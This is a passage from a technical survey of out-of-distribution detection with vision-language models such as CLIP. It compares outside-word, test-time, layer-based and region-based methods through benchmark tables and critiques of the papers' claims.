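*Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends EOE with LLaVA, a multimodal model that accepts images as well as text. For OOD classes close to the known ones, the researchers give LLaVA each known class's name and most typical photograph, and it returns labels for similar things. This worked badly for more distant OOD classes because the labels stayed too close to the photograph. For these, a language model first groups the known classes into broad categories. The researchers then ask LLaVA for something unlike those categories,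 generate a picture of it with Stable Diffusion, and show LLaVA the picture before asking for the final labels. The score is the highest softmax probability of a known class name minus a quarter of the highest probability of an outside label.

They tested this elaborate procedure on lists of birds, cars, dishes and pets, with the four standard OOD sets.

| Method | Birds | Cars | Dishes | Pets | Average |
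|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 13.9% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| Highest similarity, no softmax | 3.9% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| EOE, 12 words per class | 3.8% | 0.1% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| With generated pictures, 12 words per class | 3.9% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 1.4% |

*FPR95; lower is better.*

Detection with outside words is much better than with MCM, but hardly better than with the plain highest similarity, which uses no outside words. MCM is also a weak baseline here, since Ming and colleagues' own results for the same four lists average 2.7%, less than half the figure in the table. The generated pictures clearly help only with the list of dishes.

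### Learning outside words from the test images

The methods so far choose their outside words before they see any test images. AdaNeg (2024) starts with NegLabel's words and adds the features of test images that it confidently judges to be OOD, which lowers FPR95 to 18.9%. Similarly, InterNeg's second stage searches for a text vector that matches each confidently rejected image and adds that vector to the outside list. This lowers its FPR95 from 24.1% to 14.0%, a far larger improvement than it gets from choosing better words.

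Ye, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *TTL*, do without a vocabulary altogether. Their method, Test-time Textual Learning, gives each known class a second prompt, which also begins as "a photo of a [class]". The class name stays fixed, but the vectors for the words before it can change. Learning then proceeds as follows:

1. An existing detector, by default MCM, scores each arriving image. A threshold that splits the scores into two compact groups gives the image a provisional label, ID or OOD.
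2. After every 64 images, an update makes the second prompts more similar to the images labelled OOD and less similar to those labelled ID.
3. Some of the images labelled OOD really belong to known classes. A second loss term therefore divides them by confidence and pushes the prompts away from the less confident group.
4. A memory stores up to 2,048 of the resulting text vectors, with preference for those least similar to the known names.

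The final score is the original detector's score minus a small constant times the image's highest similarity to any stored vector. On the standard test, this lowers MCM's FPR95 from 42.8% to 12.5% and raises AUROC to 97.3%. FPR95 is 18.4% without the second loss term and 24.6% without the memory. The method takes 11.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 8.2 for MCM.

The method needs no labelled images or word list, but does need a stream of test images that includes OOD ones. Ye and colleagues looked up the ordinary words closest to the learned vectors and found "plants" and "wildflowers" for iNaturalist, and "landscape" and "campsite" for SUN. The method had evidently learned the theme of each OOD collection. A benchmark makes this easy because thousands of its OOD images share a theme. An app that receives only occasional, unrelated OOD images gives the method much less to learn from.

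The method's performance also depends on the detector that supplies the provisional labels. Ye and colleagues tested it on the near-OOD part of the OpenOOD benchmark suite, where the OOD images resemble the known ImageNet-1k classes. Adding Test-time Textual Learning to MCM reduced AUROC from 69.2% to 56.3%, presumably because too many of the labels were wrong. Adding it to FA, a stronger detector that trains its prompts on labelled ID images, raised AUROC from 78.0% to 83.3%.

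### Three properties of the embedding space

In *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) examined why outside words help. They used a simple version of the approach, with an outside list of as many generic phrases, such as "an unrelated object", as there are known classes. The numerator of their score includes only the best-matching known name, and the temperature is 1.

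They describe three properties of CLIP's embedding space:

- **Known images match their own names.** Across ImageNet-1k, the average similarity was about 0.51 to the correct name and 0.22 to the best wrong one.
- **Known images match some known name better than OOD images do.** The two distributions overlap, but the average of the highest similarity is clearly greater for ID images. MCM relies on this property.
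- **Outside phrases widen the separation.** When Lee and colleagues included them in the score, the ID and OOD distributions overlapped less on all four standard OOD sets.

The 0.51 is hard to reconcile with the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Ming and colleagues found for CLIP, so the direction of the first result is more trustworthy than its size. The third property matters most here, and the benchmark supports it. The generic phrases gave an average AUROC of 92.6% and an average FPR95 of 32.9%, which is about ten points lower than MCM's published result. Even generic phrases therefore help, though NegLabel's specific words work better.

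Lee and colleagues also compared CLIP with conventional image classifiers trained on ImageNet, testing each classifier with four scores. The best result from these classifiers was an FPR95 of 52.6% and an AUROC of 87.8%. They attribute CLIP's lead to its use of text, but CLIP also had far more training data, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. Ming and colleagues' linear classifier on CLIP's image features used no text at test time and still had an FPR95 of 35.9% with the energy score. CLIP's lead over conventional classifiers probably comes mostly from its training, and less from comparing images with words.

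### Sensitivity to wording

The same study tested how well detection holds up when the images or prompts change. AUROC stayed largely stable as noise and blur increased, although salt-and-pepper noise lowered it more than the other corruptions did. Rewording the prompts was more likely to hurt detection. Lee and colleagues replaced words in the known-class prompts with synonyms, paraphrased the prompts and changed their sentence structure, while keeping the outside phrases fixed. AUROC tended to be lower when the new prompts' vectors were further from the originals. The correlation was moderate, at about −0.42, which means distance accounts for roughly 18% of the variation in AUROC.

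They go further and call the detectors vulnerable to damaged or malicious text. Their experiments only varied the length and vocabulary of the outside phrases, so they provide little evidence about typing errors or deliberate attacks. In most applications, the developer also writes the prompts and can test them beforehand, whereas nobody controls the quality of the incoming photographs. The sensitivity is therefore mainly a reason to test prompts before use, unless users can enter class names themselves.

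Outside words for broad categories that contain the known classes consistently harmed detection. When Lee and colleagues added "pet" to the outside list for a set of cat and dog breeds, detection became considerably worse, and general terms for dishes, birds and dogs had the same effect. A photograph of a beagle matches "pet" well, which reduces the known breeds' share of the similarity. Automatic methods of finding outside words therefore have to exclude both synonyms for the known classes and categories that contain them.

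### Are text vectors poor stand-ins for images?

CLIP's image and text vectors occupy different regions of the shared space, a separation known as the modality gap. Hu and colleagues argue that this makes a class name's vector a poor prototype for the class, no matter how carefully the prompt is worded.

They first ask what the best prototype would be if labelled images were available. For class y, the prototype w_y that minimises the usual classification loss points in the direction of

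Σ_{i in y} (1 − π_iy) z_i − Σ_{i not in y} π_iy z_i

where z_i is the vector of image i and π_iy is the probability that the classifier assigns to class y for that image. The best prototype is thus a weighted sum of image vectors, in which images that the classifier gets wrong count most. It must lie in the subspace that the image vectors span. A text vector r usually has a part outside that subspace, and if ‖r_S‖ is the length of the part inside it, then

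‖r − w_y‖² ≥ 2 (1 − ‖r_S‖)

If ‖r_S‖ is 0.8, for instance, the text vector is at least 0.63 away from the best prototype.

The argument is weaker than it looks. If the image vectors span the whole space, every text vector lies inside their span and the bound is zero. This is very likely the case for CLIP-B/16 on ImageNet-1k, since the shared space has 512 dimensions and there are more than a million training images. Even if part of a text vector lies outside the image subspace, that part is at right angles to every image vector and adds nothing to their dot products. It can only shrink all the similarities for that class by the same factor. Text vectors may still be poor prototypes because they point in the wrong direction within the image subspace, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

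The practical remedy is to move the prototypes towards the images. Hu and colleagues use the text vectors of the known names and of NegLabel's 10,000 words as the initial prototypes, then compute NegLabel's score for each test image. They adjust the prototypes of the known classes when the score is at least 0.95 and the outside prototypes when it is at most 0.05, and they ignore images that score in between. CLIP's predicted probabilities serve as the labels for each adjustment. The final score uses the same share formula as before, with the learned prototypes in place of the text vectors.

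This cuts NegLabel's FPR95 on the standard test from 25.4% to 12.8% and raises AUROC to 97.8%. A convergence theorem guarantees that, over a long stream, the average loss approaches that of the best fixed set of prototypes. But the loss is measured against CLIP's predictions, so the prototypes can converge on CLIP's mistakes.

In *Mitigating the Modality Gap*, Wang, Riddell and colleagues add image prototypes of the known classes to the text prototypes, which requires a few labelled images per class.

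Xu, Xu and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same modality gap. They argue that a detector should avoid comparing images with images because CLIP learned to compare images with text. Their method, InterNeg, therefore converts even the test images it rejects into text vectors. Yet its FPR95 of 14.0% is close to the 12.8% of Hu and colleagues, and Test-time Textual Learning reaches 12.5% by changing only text. All three methods learn from the test images, which explains their success better than any one account of the modality gap does.

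### When no outside word fits

If an unfamiliar object matches none of the outside words, the share formula compares it with poor alternatives and may accept it with high confidence, as with the wolf and the teapot. In Ye and colleagues' tests with CIFAR-100 as the class list, CSP accepted 99.4% of a collection of house numbers as ID, compared with 67.7% for MCM, evidently because CSP's vocabulary had little that fitted a house number better than the known names did. Averaged over six OOD sets, CSP's FPR95 was 71.0% and MCM's was 73.1%, so CSP lost nearly all of the advantage it had on ImageNet. Ye and colleagues describe the outside labels of CSP and AdaNeg as tailored to the ImageNet-1k benchmark.

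NegLabel has a related weakness because it keeps the words least similar to the known names. For a list of dog breeds, it is likely to discard "wolf", the word the breed app needs. On OpenOOD's near-OOD images for ImageNet-1k, its FPR95 is 69.5%, which is better than MCM's 79.0% but much worse than NegLabel's own 25.4% on the standard test.

Two recent methods try to detect such images without naming them. *PWLR* (Jia and Wang, 2026) has a multimodal model describe visible details that favour one known class over a similar one, such as an African grey parrot over a jacamar, another bird with colourful tail feathers. It keeps only descriptions that fit the right class's training images better than those of other classes. At test time, it selects the five most plausible classes and checks small crops of the image for details that support each class against its closest rivals. It accepts the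 image if at least one class fits both the whole picture and the details.

Jia and Wang report consistent improvements on tests with 100 ImageNet classes, including near-OOD tests. The approach is limited because a detail that distinguishes a husky from a malamute may not distinguish a husky from a wolf, and the detector has no descriptions of wolves.

*Beyond Raw Similarity* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2026) instead compares CLIP with a version adapted to a few labelled ID images. Each version produces an image vector and one text vector per class, so each class has four image–text similarities. The method, MM-Log, adds up each class's four similarities and computes the energy score from the sums. An OOD image may match the adapted version through some accidental feature of the training images, but it also has to match the original CLIP to keep a high score.

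Tamang and colleagues prove that the sum of the four similarities cannot exceed 4 cos(α/2) cos(β/2), where α and β are the angles by which adaptation has turned the image and text vectors. This bound is loose at realistic similarities. If all four were 0.3, the top of CLIP's usual range, their sum would be 1.2, and the bound falls that low only when both vectors have turned by about 114 degrees. Adaptation probably raises some of the similarities, but the angles would still have to be large for the bound to matter. The support for the method therefore comes from its experiments, in which they report better results than strong CLIP-based detectors on near, far and hard OOD sets.

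### The best image-level results

The table gives the main results for CLIP-B/16 with ImageNet-1k as the class list. The near-OOD column refers to OpenOOD.

| Method | What it uses besides the class names | Standard FPR95 | Standard AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | Nothing | 43.9% | 90.8% | 79.0% |
| CLIPN | Training on auxiliary data | 31.1% | 93.1% | – |
| EOE | A language model | 30.1% | 93.0% | – |
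| NegLabel | A vocabulary | 25.4% | 94.2% | 69.5% |
| CSP | A larger vocabulary | 17.5% | 95.8% | – |
| AdaNeg with NegLabel | A vocabulary and the test stream | 18.9% | 96.7% | 67.5% |
| InterNeg | A vocabulary, 16 images per class and the test stream | 14.0% | 97.4% | 65.4% |
| Learned prototypes (Hu and colleagues) | A vocabulary and the test stream | 12.8% | 97.8% | 52.9% |
| Test-time Textual Learning with MCM | The test stream | 12.5% | 97.3% | 89.4% |
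| Test-time Textual Learning with NegLabel | A vocabulary and the test stream | 8.2% | 98.3% | – |
| Test-time Textual Learning with FA | Labelled ID images and the test stream | 5.9% | 98.8% | 56.5% |

The figures come from several papers, and results for the same method differ between runs. NegLabel's standard FPR95 varies by less than one point between papers, but Ye and colleagues measured 84.2% for MCM on the near-OOD images, about five points more than the table shows.

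Test-time Textual Learning with FA has the best standard result in the table, and the learned prototypes have the best near-OOD result. Both methods change as they process the test images, so the same photograph can receive a different score depending on what came before it. Among detectors that judge every image independently, CSP has the best standard result, at 17.5%. Even the best of these methods accepts more than half of the OOD images that resemble the known classes at the usual threshold.

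## What information is lost when an image is reduced to one vector?

When an image is reduced to one vector, familiar surroundings can obscure a small unfamiliar object. The vector can also lack details that the encoder represented in its earlier layers. Nearly all the detectors described so far score this single vector, so these losses affect them regardless of which words they compare the vector with.

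### How the encoder pools an image

Pooling is easiest to see in the versions of CLIP that use a convolutional network (a ResNet) instead of a vision transformer, because there it happens in one step at the end. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, write that step as

z = Proj( Σ_i a_i v(x_i) ), where a_i = softmax_i( q(x̄) · k(x_i) / D )

Here x_i is the feature at place i in the image and x̄ is the average of these features. The trained linear maps q, k and v produce the attention queries, keys and values, and D is a constant. The weights a_i add up to 1, and Proj maps the result into the space of the text vectors. A vision transformer's class token uses the same kind of attention, but in every layer.

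This formula does not include the class list, so a photograph of a husky on a sofa gets the same vector whether the user has listed dog breeds or furniture. That vector combines information about the dog and the sofa.

Because v and Proj are linear, the global feature's similarity to a class name is a weighted average of the similarities at each place, apart from the final scaling to length 1. Suppose the dog's part of the photograph has similarities of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.20 to three breeds, so the highest is 0.06 above their average. The sofa matches all three equally badly, so its lead is zero. If the dog and the sofa get equal weight, the lead for the whole image is 0.03. If the dog gets only a sixth of the weight, the lead falls to 0.01, the same as for the unknown image in the earlier MCM example, and MCM will probably reject the photograph, even though it shows a husky.

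Miyai and colleagues tested MCM on Pascal-VOC photographs that each contain both known and unknown objects. With 14 known classes, its FPR95 was 8.2% on iNaturalist, 28.6% on SUN and 51.7% on Textures. With Ming and colleagues' list of 20 ImageNet classes, MCM's FPR95 averaged 2.6% on the standard sets. The collections differ in other ways, so mixed content may explain only part of the gap.

A detector can also make the opposite error and accept an image because a known object outweighs an unknown one. Whether this counts as an error depends on the application. For example, most ImageNet photographs of stretchers also show people, an unlisted class, so a detector that rejected every image containing an unlisted object would reject most of these photographs.

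### Dilution and cancellation

Suppose an unfamiliar object covers 8 of an image's 196 patches and shifts each of their vectors by a distance d in the same direction. If the other patches stay the same, the plain average moves by

(8 / 196) × d ≈ 0.04d

Averaging also reduces ordinary variation, which partly compensates for this dilution. If the patches vary independently with a standard deviation of σ along the direction of the shift, their average has a standard deviation of only σ/14. The shift is then 0.57 d/σ standard deviations. If a detector were given the locations of the eight shifted patches and averaged only those, the shift would be 2.8 d/σ standard deviations, about five times as large. When the patches vary together, as when the lighting changes, averaging reduces the variation less, and the disadvantage of averaging all the patches grows.

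Attention can reduce or worsen dilution. If each of the eight patches gets ten times the weight of an ordinary patch, the pooled vector moves by 0.30d. If each gets a tenth of the ordinary weight, the vector moves by only 0.004d, so a small object can have almost no effect on the vector when the class token gives more weight to the background.

Averaging can also remove a difference between ID and OOD inputs that is present in every token. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber et al., 2026) illustrates this with inputs of two tokens, each with two coordinates. In an ID input, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In an OOD input, they lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both pairs average to roughly (0, 0), so no score computed from the average can separate the two kinds of input, even though any one token would be enough to tell them apart.

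Multiplying each token's two coordinates before averaging gives about 1 for ID inputs and −1 for OOD inputs, which separates them perfectly. Averaging can therefore preserve the difference if a suitable nonlinear step comes first. A vision transformer has many nonlinear steps before its final pooling, so cancellation in a real encoder is possible but not inevitable.

### Learning how to pool

AP-OOD replaces the plain average with learned attention. It builds on the Mahalanobis distance, which can be written as a sum over directions w_j, each comparing an input's average token z̄ with the average μ of the training data:

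d² = Σ_j (w_j · z̄ − w_j · μ)²

AP-OOD computes a separate pooled vector for each direction. The weight of token z_s in that vector is

p_s = softmax_s( β z_s · w_j )

so tokens that point along w_j count more. The reference value μ_j comes from pooling all the training tokens in the same way. Training adjusts the directions to make the distances of ID inputs small, while a second term, −Σ log ‖w_j‖², stops the directions from shrinking to zero. At β = 0, all tokens get equal weight and the method reduces to the distance between plain averages.

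A single direction, w = (1, 1), is enough to separate the ID and OOD inputs in the two-token example. The ID tokens have dot products of 2 and −2 with w. At β = 1, their weights are 0.982 and 0.018, which gives a pooled value of 1.93. Both OOD tokens have a dot product of 0, so their pooled value is 0. The squared distance from the training data is therefore about 3.7 for the OOD input and about 0 for the ID input.

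Hofmann and colleagues tested the method mainly on language models. One model summarised news articles from the XSUM collection, and the OOD inputs were articles from other news sources, Reddit posts and chat dialogues. The method's average FPR95 was 4.67%, compared with 27.84% for the best earlier method. The improvement was smaller on WMT15, an English-to-French translation collection, where the average was 70.37%, compared with 77.08%.

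The translation comparison provides little evidence about pooling because the earlier method was perplexity, which measures how improbable a model's output is under that model and does not average token vectors. The table separates the two kinds of baseline and also includes a small language model trained on the Pile, a broad collection of text.

| ID data | Tokens scored | Best method with averaged tokens | Best method with output probabilities | AP-OOD |
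|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Input | 27.8% | – | 4.7% |
| XSUM | Output | 32.3% | 56.3% | 16.3% |
| WMT15 | Input | 80.3% | – | 75.3% |
| WMT15 | Output | 81.1% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| The Pile | Input | 76.1% | 59.3% | 55.8% |

*Average FPR95; lower is better.*

AP-OOD beats the averaged tokens in every row, by 5 to 23 points. In the most direct test of pooling, which changes only β, equal weights gave an FPR95 of 58.6% on XSUM inputs and β = 0.25 gave 4.0%. This gap somewhat overstates how much averaging hurts, since the ordinary Mahalanobis distance reached 39.7% with the same averaged tokens. The search for settings also used a separate set of OOD texts, so even the version trained only on ID data benefited somewhat from outlier data.

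All of this evidence comes from language. The result closest to images comes from sound recordings of machines, which Hofmann and colleagues converted into spectrograms and cut into patches for a transformer. AP-OOD had an FPR95 of 22.4%, compared with 36.4% for the classifier's highest softmax probability. That baseline doesn't average tokens either, so the improvement may not come from better pooling.

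The XSUM result would carry over to CLIP only if the patch tokens of unfamiliar images differed in ways that the global feature misses. CLIP's global feature is harder to beat than a plain average because it already comes from trained attention. The patch tokens would also have to represent their parts of the image reliably, and the user would need enough ID images to learn the directions. Hofmann and colleagues trained on 100,000 ID texts, whereas MCM needs no training images.

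It is also unclear whether the method finds small unfamiliar parts. When Hofmann and colleagues inspected some OOD outputs, they found it hard to identify one or a few tokens that made an output unusual. So even if the method is better at detecting that a whole input is unfamiliar, its attention weights may not point to an unfamiliar object in a photograph.

### Patch tokens and AI-generated images

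In *PatchHead*, Qi, Fang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence from images, though for a different task. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-generated images and tested it on nine other datasets, many with images from generators absent from its training data. Traces of generation can be faint and spread over the image, so the task is a reasonable test of what a single vector loses.

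The encoder is DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on images without text. PatchHead puts DINOv3's patch tokens back into their two-dimensional grid and combines each with its neighbours through a small convolution. It then applies a nonlinear step and another linear map, averages the results, and classifies the image. The alternatives in the table use the same encoder and training data.

| Input to the final classifier | Average balanced accuracy |
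|---|---|
| Class token | 93.9% |
| Plain average of the patch tokens | 93.6% |
| PatchHead with shuffled patch positions | 94.3% |
| PatchHead | 94.6% |

*Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on real and on generated images.*

The plain average of the patches did slightly worse than the class token, so access to the patches was not enough. Processing them before averaging helped, as the two-token example would suggest. A larger classifier on the class token stayed at 93.9%, so extra capacity alone doesn't explain the gain.

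The gain is small, however. PatchHead beats the best earlier detector by 3.0 points, but using the class token with the same encoder and training already gives 2.3 of them. Qi and colleagues call the effect of shuffling the patches substantial, although keeping them in their original positions adds only 0.3 points. Most of that difference comes from one of the nine datasets, and on another the shuffled version scored a point higher.

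PatchHead also learned from labelled real and generated images. An OOD detector usually has no examples of the unfamiliar objects it must detect, so it cannot learn in the same way which patterns among the patches matter.

### What the last layer leaves out

The second kind of loss concerns depth. A vision transformer such as CLIP-B/16 processes the image in 12 layers, and standard detectors use only the output of the last. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, tested whether the earlier layers contain anything useful for detection. Their method extends MCM without training the model:

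1. It takes one vector for the image at each layer and applies CLIP's final projection to it, so that every layer's vector can be compared with the class names.
2. It computes an MCM score for each layer.
3. It averages the scores of up to five layers, always including the last.
4. To choose the layers, it computes the averaged scores of unlabelled ID images for many combinations and picks the combination whose histogram of scores has the lowest entropy.

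Early layers matched colours and textures more often, while object names matched mainly in layers 9 to 12. A single intermediate layer rarely detected out-of-distribution images better than the last layer, but combinations of layers often did. The table shows FPR95 for CLIP-B/16 with ImageNet-1k as the class list.

| OOD set | Last layer only | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.7% | 16.0% |
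| SUN | 37.4% | 45.6% |
| Places | 43.7% | 35.7% |
| Textures | 57.3% | 25.5% |
| Average | 42.3% | 30.7% |

The large improvement on Textures fits the idea that the last layer discards surface detail. But Meza De la Jara and colleagues write that detection improves most on scenes, because early layers retain layout and background, and less on Textures and iNaturalist. Their results for this model show nearly the opposite, and performance on SUN, which contains scenes, gets worse.

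The benefit also depends on the model. Average FPR95 fell from 45.6% to 29.0% on CLIP-B/32, which uses larger patches, but barely changed on the larger CLIP-L/14, from 37.2% to 37.1%. On two near-OOD sets, the average fell from 85.1% to 74.8%, so the method still accepted about three quarters of the OOD images. The method can also be combined with CSP, which uses outside words, and lowered CSP's FPR95 on the standard test from 17.5% to 15.5%.

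The rule for choosing layers has a weak rationale. Low entropy means that the ID images have similar scores, but a score that gave every image the same value would have the lowest possible entropy and detect nothing. Still, combinations with low entropy tended to have lower FPR95. Random combinations performed about as well on average but varied far more, so the rule mainly helps to avoid bad choices. The best combinations for ImageNet and Pascal-VOC were mostly different, so a new class list needs its own sample of ID images.

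Meza De la Jara and colleagues offer a proof that averaging layers helps, but half of its conclusion cannot be true. In that half, they claim that the average score differs more between ID and OOD images than any single layer's score does. The difference in the average score is the average of the layers' differences, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

Averaging scores across layers can still help by reducing noise. Suppose the mean ID and OOD scores differ by 2 in one layer and by 1.5 in another, and the scores in each layer have a standard deviation of 1, with independent errors. After averaging, the means differ by 1.75 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the two groups are about 2.5 standard deviations apart, compared with 2 for the better layer alone.

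### Paths through the layers

Two images might have similar final vectors but different intermediate ones. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examines whether an image's vectors change across layers in a familiar way. The method records one global vector z_l at each layer l and subtracts the average vector of the image's class at that layer. The remainder, r_l, describes how the image departs from the typical path of its class. For a test image, the method estimates the class from the final vector.

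A small network, trained on ID images, predicts each remainder from the one before. The surprise score adds up the prediction errors over all layers and coordinates:

D(x) = Σ_l Σ_d (r_{l+1,d} − r̂_{l+1,d})² / σ²_{l,d}

Here r̂ is the prediction, and σ² is the usual squared error for that coordinate on ID images. Dividing by σ² makes an error count more in coordinates where ID images are easy to predict. The method then removes the part of D that a linear function of an existing final-layer score can predict, and adds 0.3 times the rest to that score. The factor of 0.3 was the same in all experiments.

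The main tests covered 38 image encoders on four ID datasets, for 152 combinations. The existing score was Mahalanobis++, which scales features to length 1 before computing the Mahalanobis distance. Adding the path lowered FPR95 in 131 combinations, and by 4.3 points on average over all 152. Average FPR95 fell from 42.9% to 40.8% on near-OOD images and from 24.8% to 19.2% on far-OOD images. The improvement was less consistent on ImageNet-1k, where 27 of the 38 encoders improved.

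Any second score might help a detector, so De la Jara and colleagues compared several on a subset of 24 combinations. Adding the path score lowered FPR95 by 3.4 points on average, adding another Mahalanobis variant lowered it by 3.1, and adding random numbers raised it by 0.8. The path score still lowered FPR95 by 2.7 points when added after the other variant, so the two scores contain partly different information.

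Most of the encoders were not vision-language models. When the existing score measured the distance to the nearest training images, the two CLIP models and DINOv2, an image-only encoder, improved on all four datasets, with an average reduction of 13.0 points. These tests required labelled ID images, typically 80 per class for ImageNet, and none compared the images with class names as MCM does.

It is less clear that the path itself matters. The prediction network worked about as well when the researchers put the layers in a fixed but scrambled order, and predicting backwards was easier than predicting forwards. They did not test whether a detector would do equally well with the same vectors in no order at all. The results are therefore stronger evidence for using earlier layers than for any particular account of how the vectors change between layers.

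De la Jara and colleagues also point out that a trained network is deterministic, so later layers can discard information about an image but cannot create it. In a vision transformer, this applies to all the tokens taken together. An individual token, such as the class token, can still gain information from the patches, so it can contain more about the image at the end than in earlier layers. This helps explain why the last layer is usually the best single choice, even though earlier layers add some information.

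The path method keeps only one global vector per layer, so it improves on the last layer without using any local features. For CLIP-B/16 on ImageNet-1k, combining one vector from each of several layers gave an FPR95 of 30.7%, lower than the 35.3% that Miyai, Yu and colleagues got by adding region features from the last layer to MCM. An improvement over the last layer's global feature therefore doesn't by itself show that a detector needs to examine separate regions. De la Jara and colleagues leave paths of individual patches to future work and propose testing them against local features from the last layer alone.

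## Does scoring each image region improve detection?

Region scores improve detection when they are added to the whole-image score, but not when they replace it. Adding the best-matching region's score to MCM lowers CLIP's average FPR95 on the standard test from 42.7% to 35.3%. The region score alone has an FPR95 of 73.6%. Training the prompts on regions has lowered FPR95 to 21.4%, but CSP reaches 17.5% with outside words and no training images.

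### Getting a vector for each region

In the ResNet pooling formula from the previous section, the linear projection can equally come before the weighted sum:

z = Σ_i a_i Proj( v(x_i) )

To get region features, Miyai and colleagues drop the weighted sum and keep its individual terms:

z_i = Proj( v(x_i) )

Each z_i has the same length as a text vector, so a detector can compare it with the class names. This needs no training because v and Proj are already part of CLIP. Zhou and colleagues introduced the technique in 2022 for segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every part of an image. A similar step works for vision transformers, such as CLIP-B/16, which yields one region feature for each of its 196 patches in a single pass.

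However, OpenAI trained CLIP to match only the pooled vector z with captions, so the training did not directly require each z_i to match the content of its own region. The encoder's earlier layers also mix information among the patches, so a region feature can contain information from the rest of the image.

### One matching region is enough

Local Maximum Concept Matching (L-MCM) applies MCM's softmax to every region and takes the highest value over all regions i and class names k:

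S_L-MCM = max_{i,k} exp(cos(z_i, t_k) / τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(z_i, t_j) / τ)

GL-MCM adds this to the image-level score, with a weight λ:

S_GL-MCM = S_MCM + λ S_L-MCM

As in MCM, the temperature τ is 1. Lowering it to CLIP's usual 0.01 raised GL-MCM's FPR95 on ImageNet-1k from 35.3% to 50.7%.

The following invented example uses the class list husky, beagle and poodle. The husky's regions have similarities of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.20 to the three names, and the teapot's have 0.15, 0.15 and 0.14. In the photograph of both, each object gets half of the pooling weight. (The example ignores the final scaling of the vectors to length 1.)

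| Photograph | MCM | L-MCM | GL-MCM, λ = 0.5 | GL-MCM, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky alone | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.530 | 0.707 |
| Husky and teapot | 0.344 | 0.354 | 0.521 | 0.698 |
| Teapot alone | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.502 | 0.669 |

MCM scores the mixed photograph halfway between the other two, so a strict threshold would reject it. L-MCM gives it the same score as the husky alone. L-MCM takes the maximum over regions, so adding a second object cannot lower the score if the husky's region features stay the same. L-MCM therefore measures whether any known object is present, and it does not detect an unknown object next to a known one. A larger λ moves the mixed photograph's score closer to the husky's, from halfway under MCM to two thirds of the way at λ = 0.5 and three quarters at λ = 1.

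Taking the maximum over regions also makes accidental matches more likely. Suppose each region of an OOD image has a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold. If the 196 regions were independent, 86% of OOD images would exceed the threshold. Real regions resemble their neighbours, so the effect is weaker, but it helps explain why L-MCM does badly on its own.

### How L-MCM and GL-MCM performed

Miyai and colleagues compared the three scores on ImageNet-1k and on two collections, MS-COCO and Pascal-VOC, in which every ID image shows objects of one known class together with unlisted objects. For MS-COCO they used 5,000 photographs, with 60 known and 20 unlisted classes. The Pascal-VOC test is the one from the previous section.

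| ID images | MCM | L-MCM | GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 42.7% / 90.8% | 73.6% / 73.7% | 35.3% / 91.5% |
| MS-COCO | 74.0% / 85.6% | 65.3% / 83.7% | 62.2% / 87.9% |
| Pascal-VOC | 38.9% / 92.9% | 48.7% / 88.1% | 31.1% / 93.8% |

*FPR95 / AUROC, averaged over the OOD sets.*

L-MCM was not reliably better than MCM even on mixed photographs, which should suit it best. On MS-COCO, its FPR95 was better (lower) but its AUROC was worse, and on Pascal-VOC it did worse by both measures. One reason is that a region shows only part of a large object. In one comparison, MCM wrongly rejected a photograph with a small cradle, while L-MCM wrongly rejected one in which a jacamar filled much of the frame. GL-MCM accepted both.

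Miyai and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for ImageNet, where one object usually dominates, and to 1 for the mixed photographs. The larger value suits users who want to accept any image containing a known object. For ImageNet-1k itself, the choice hardly matters. In *LoCoOp*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) used λ = 1 on ImageNet-1k too and measured an FPR95 of 35.5% and an AUROC of 90.8%.

GL-MCM is also fairly fast, taking 32 milliseconds per image, compared with 19 for MCM and 87 for Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts class names as text. Grounding DINO's AUROC on MS-COCO was 87.2%, slightly below GL-MCM's, and it cannot take a list of 1,000 classes because its text input is limited in length.

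### Why region scores fail on textures

L-MCM classified 92.4% of the Textures images as ID. GL-MCM's FPR95 on Textures was 55.2%, only slightly better than MCM's 57.8%, but its AUROC was lower, at 85.5% compared with 86.1%. With MS-COCO as the ID dataset, GL-MCM's FPR95 on Textures was seven percentage points worse than MCM's.

A likely reason is that a close-up of a surface can look just like part of a known object. ImageNet's classes include honeycomb, spider web and chain-link fence, and the Textures collection has categories for honeycombed and cobwebbed surfaces. The pattern also fills the frame, so many regions could match a known class and raise the maximum score.

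The result also depends on the encoder, so that explanation is incomplete. With CLIP's ResNet-50 and the same images and class names, adding the region score lowered FPR95 on Textures from 60.0% to 46.1%. It did not help ResNet-50 on iNaturalist, where the vision transformer had improved most. The way the transformer forms its region features must therefore contribute to the problem.

Better region features improve detection. Miyai and colleagues replaced CLIP's own features with those of SAN, a small add-on network for segmentation. On ImageNet-1k, L-MCM's FPR95 fell from 73.6% to 48.3%, and GL-MCM's fell from 35.3% to 32.9%. On Pascal-VOC, GL-MCM's FPR95 fell from 31.1% to 16.3%, below CLIPN's 21.8%, and L-MCM alone did almost as well, at 16.4%. Much of L-MCM's weakness thus comes from CLIP's region features rather than from scoring regions.

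### Training prompts to ignore the background

LoCoOp also uses regions during training. It extends CoOp, which replaces the words "a photo of a" with 16 trainable vectors and adjusts them on a few labelled images per class, while both encoders stay fixed. CoOp moves each class name's text vector towards whole photographs, including their backgrounds. If most husky photographs contain snow, the text vector for "husky" may move towards snow, which would raise the score of an unrelated snowy scene.

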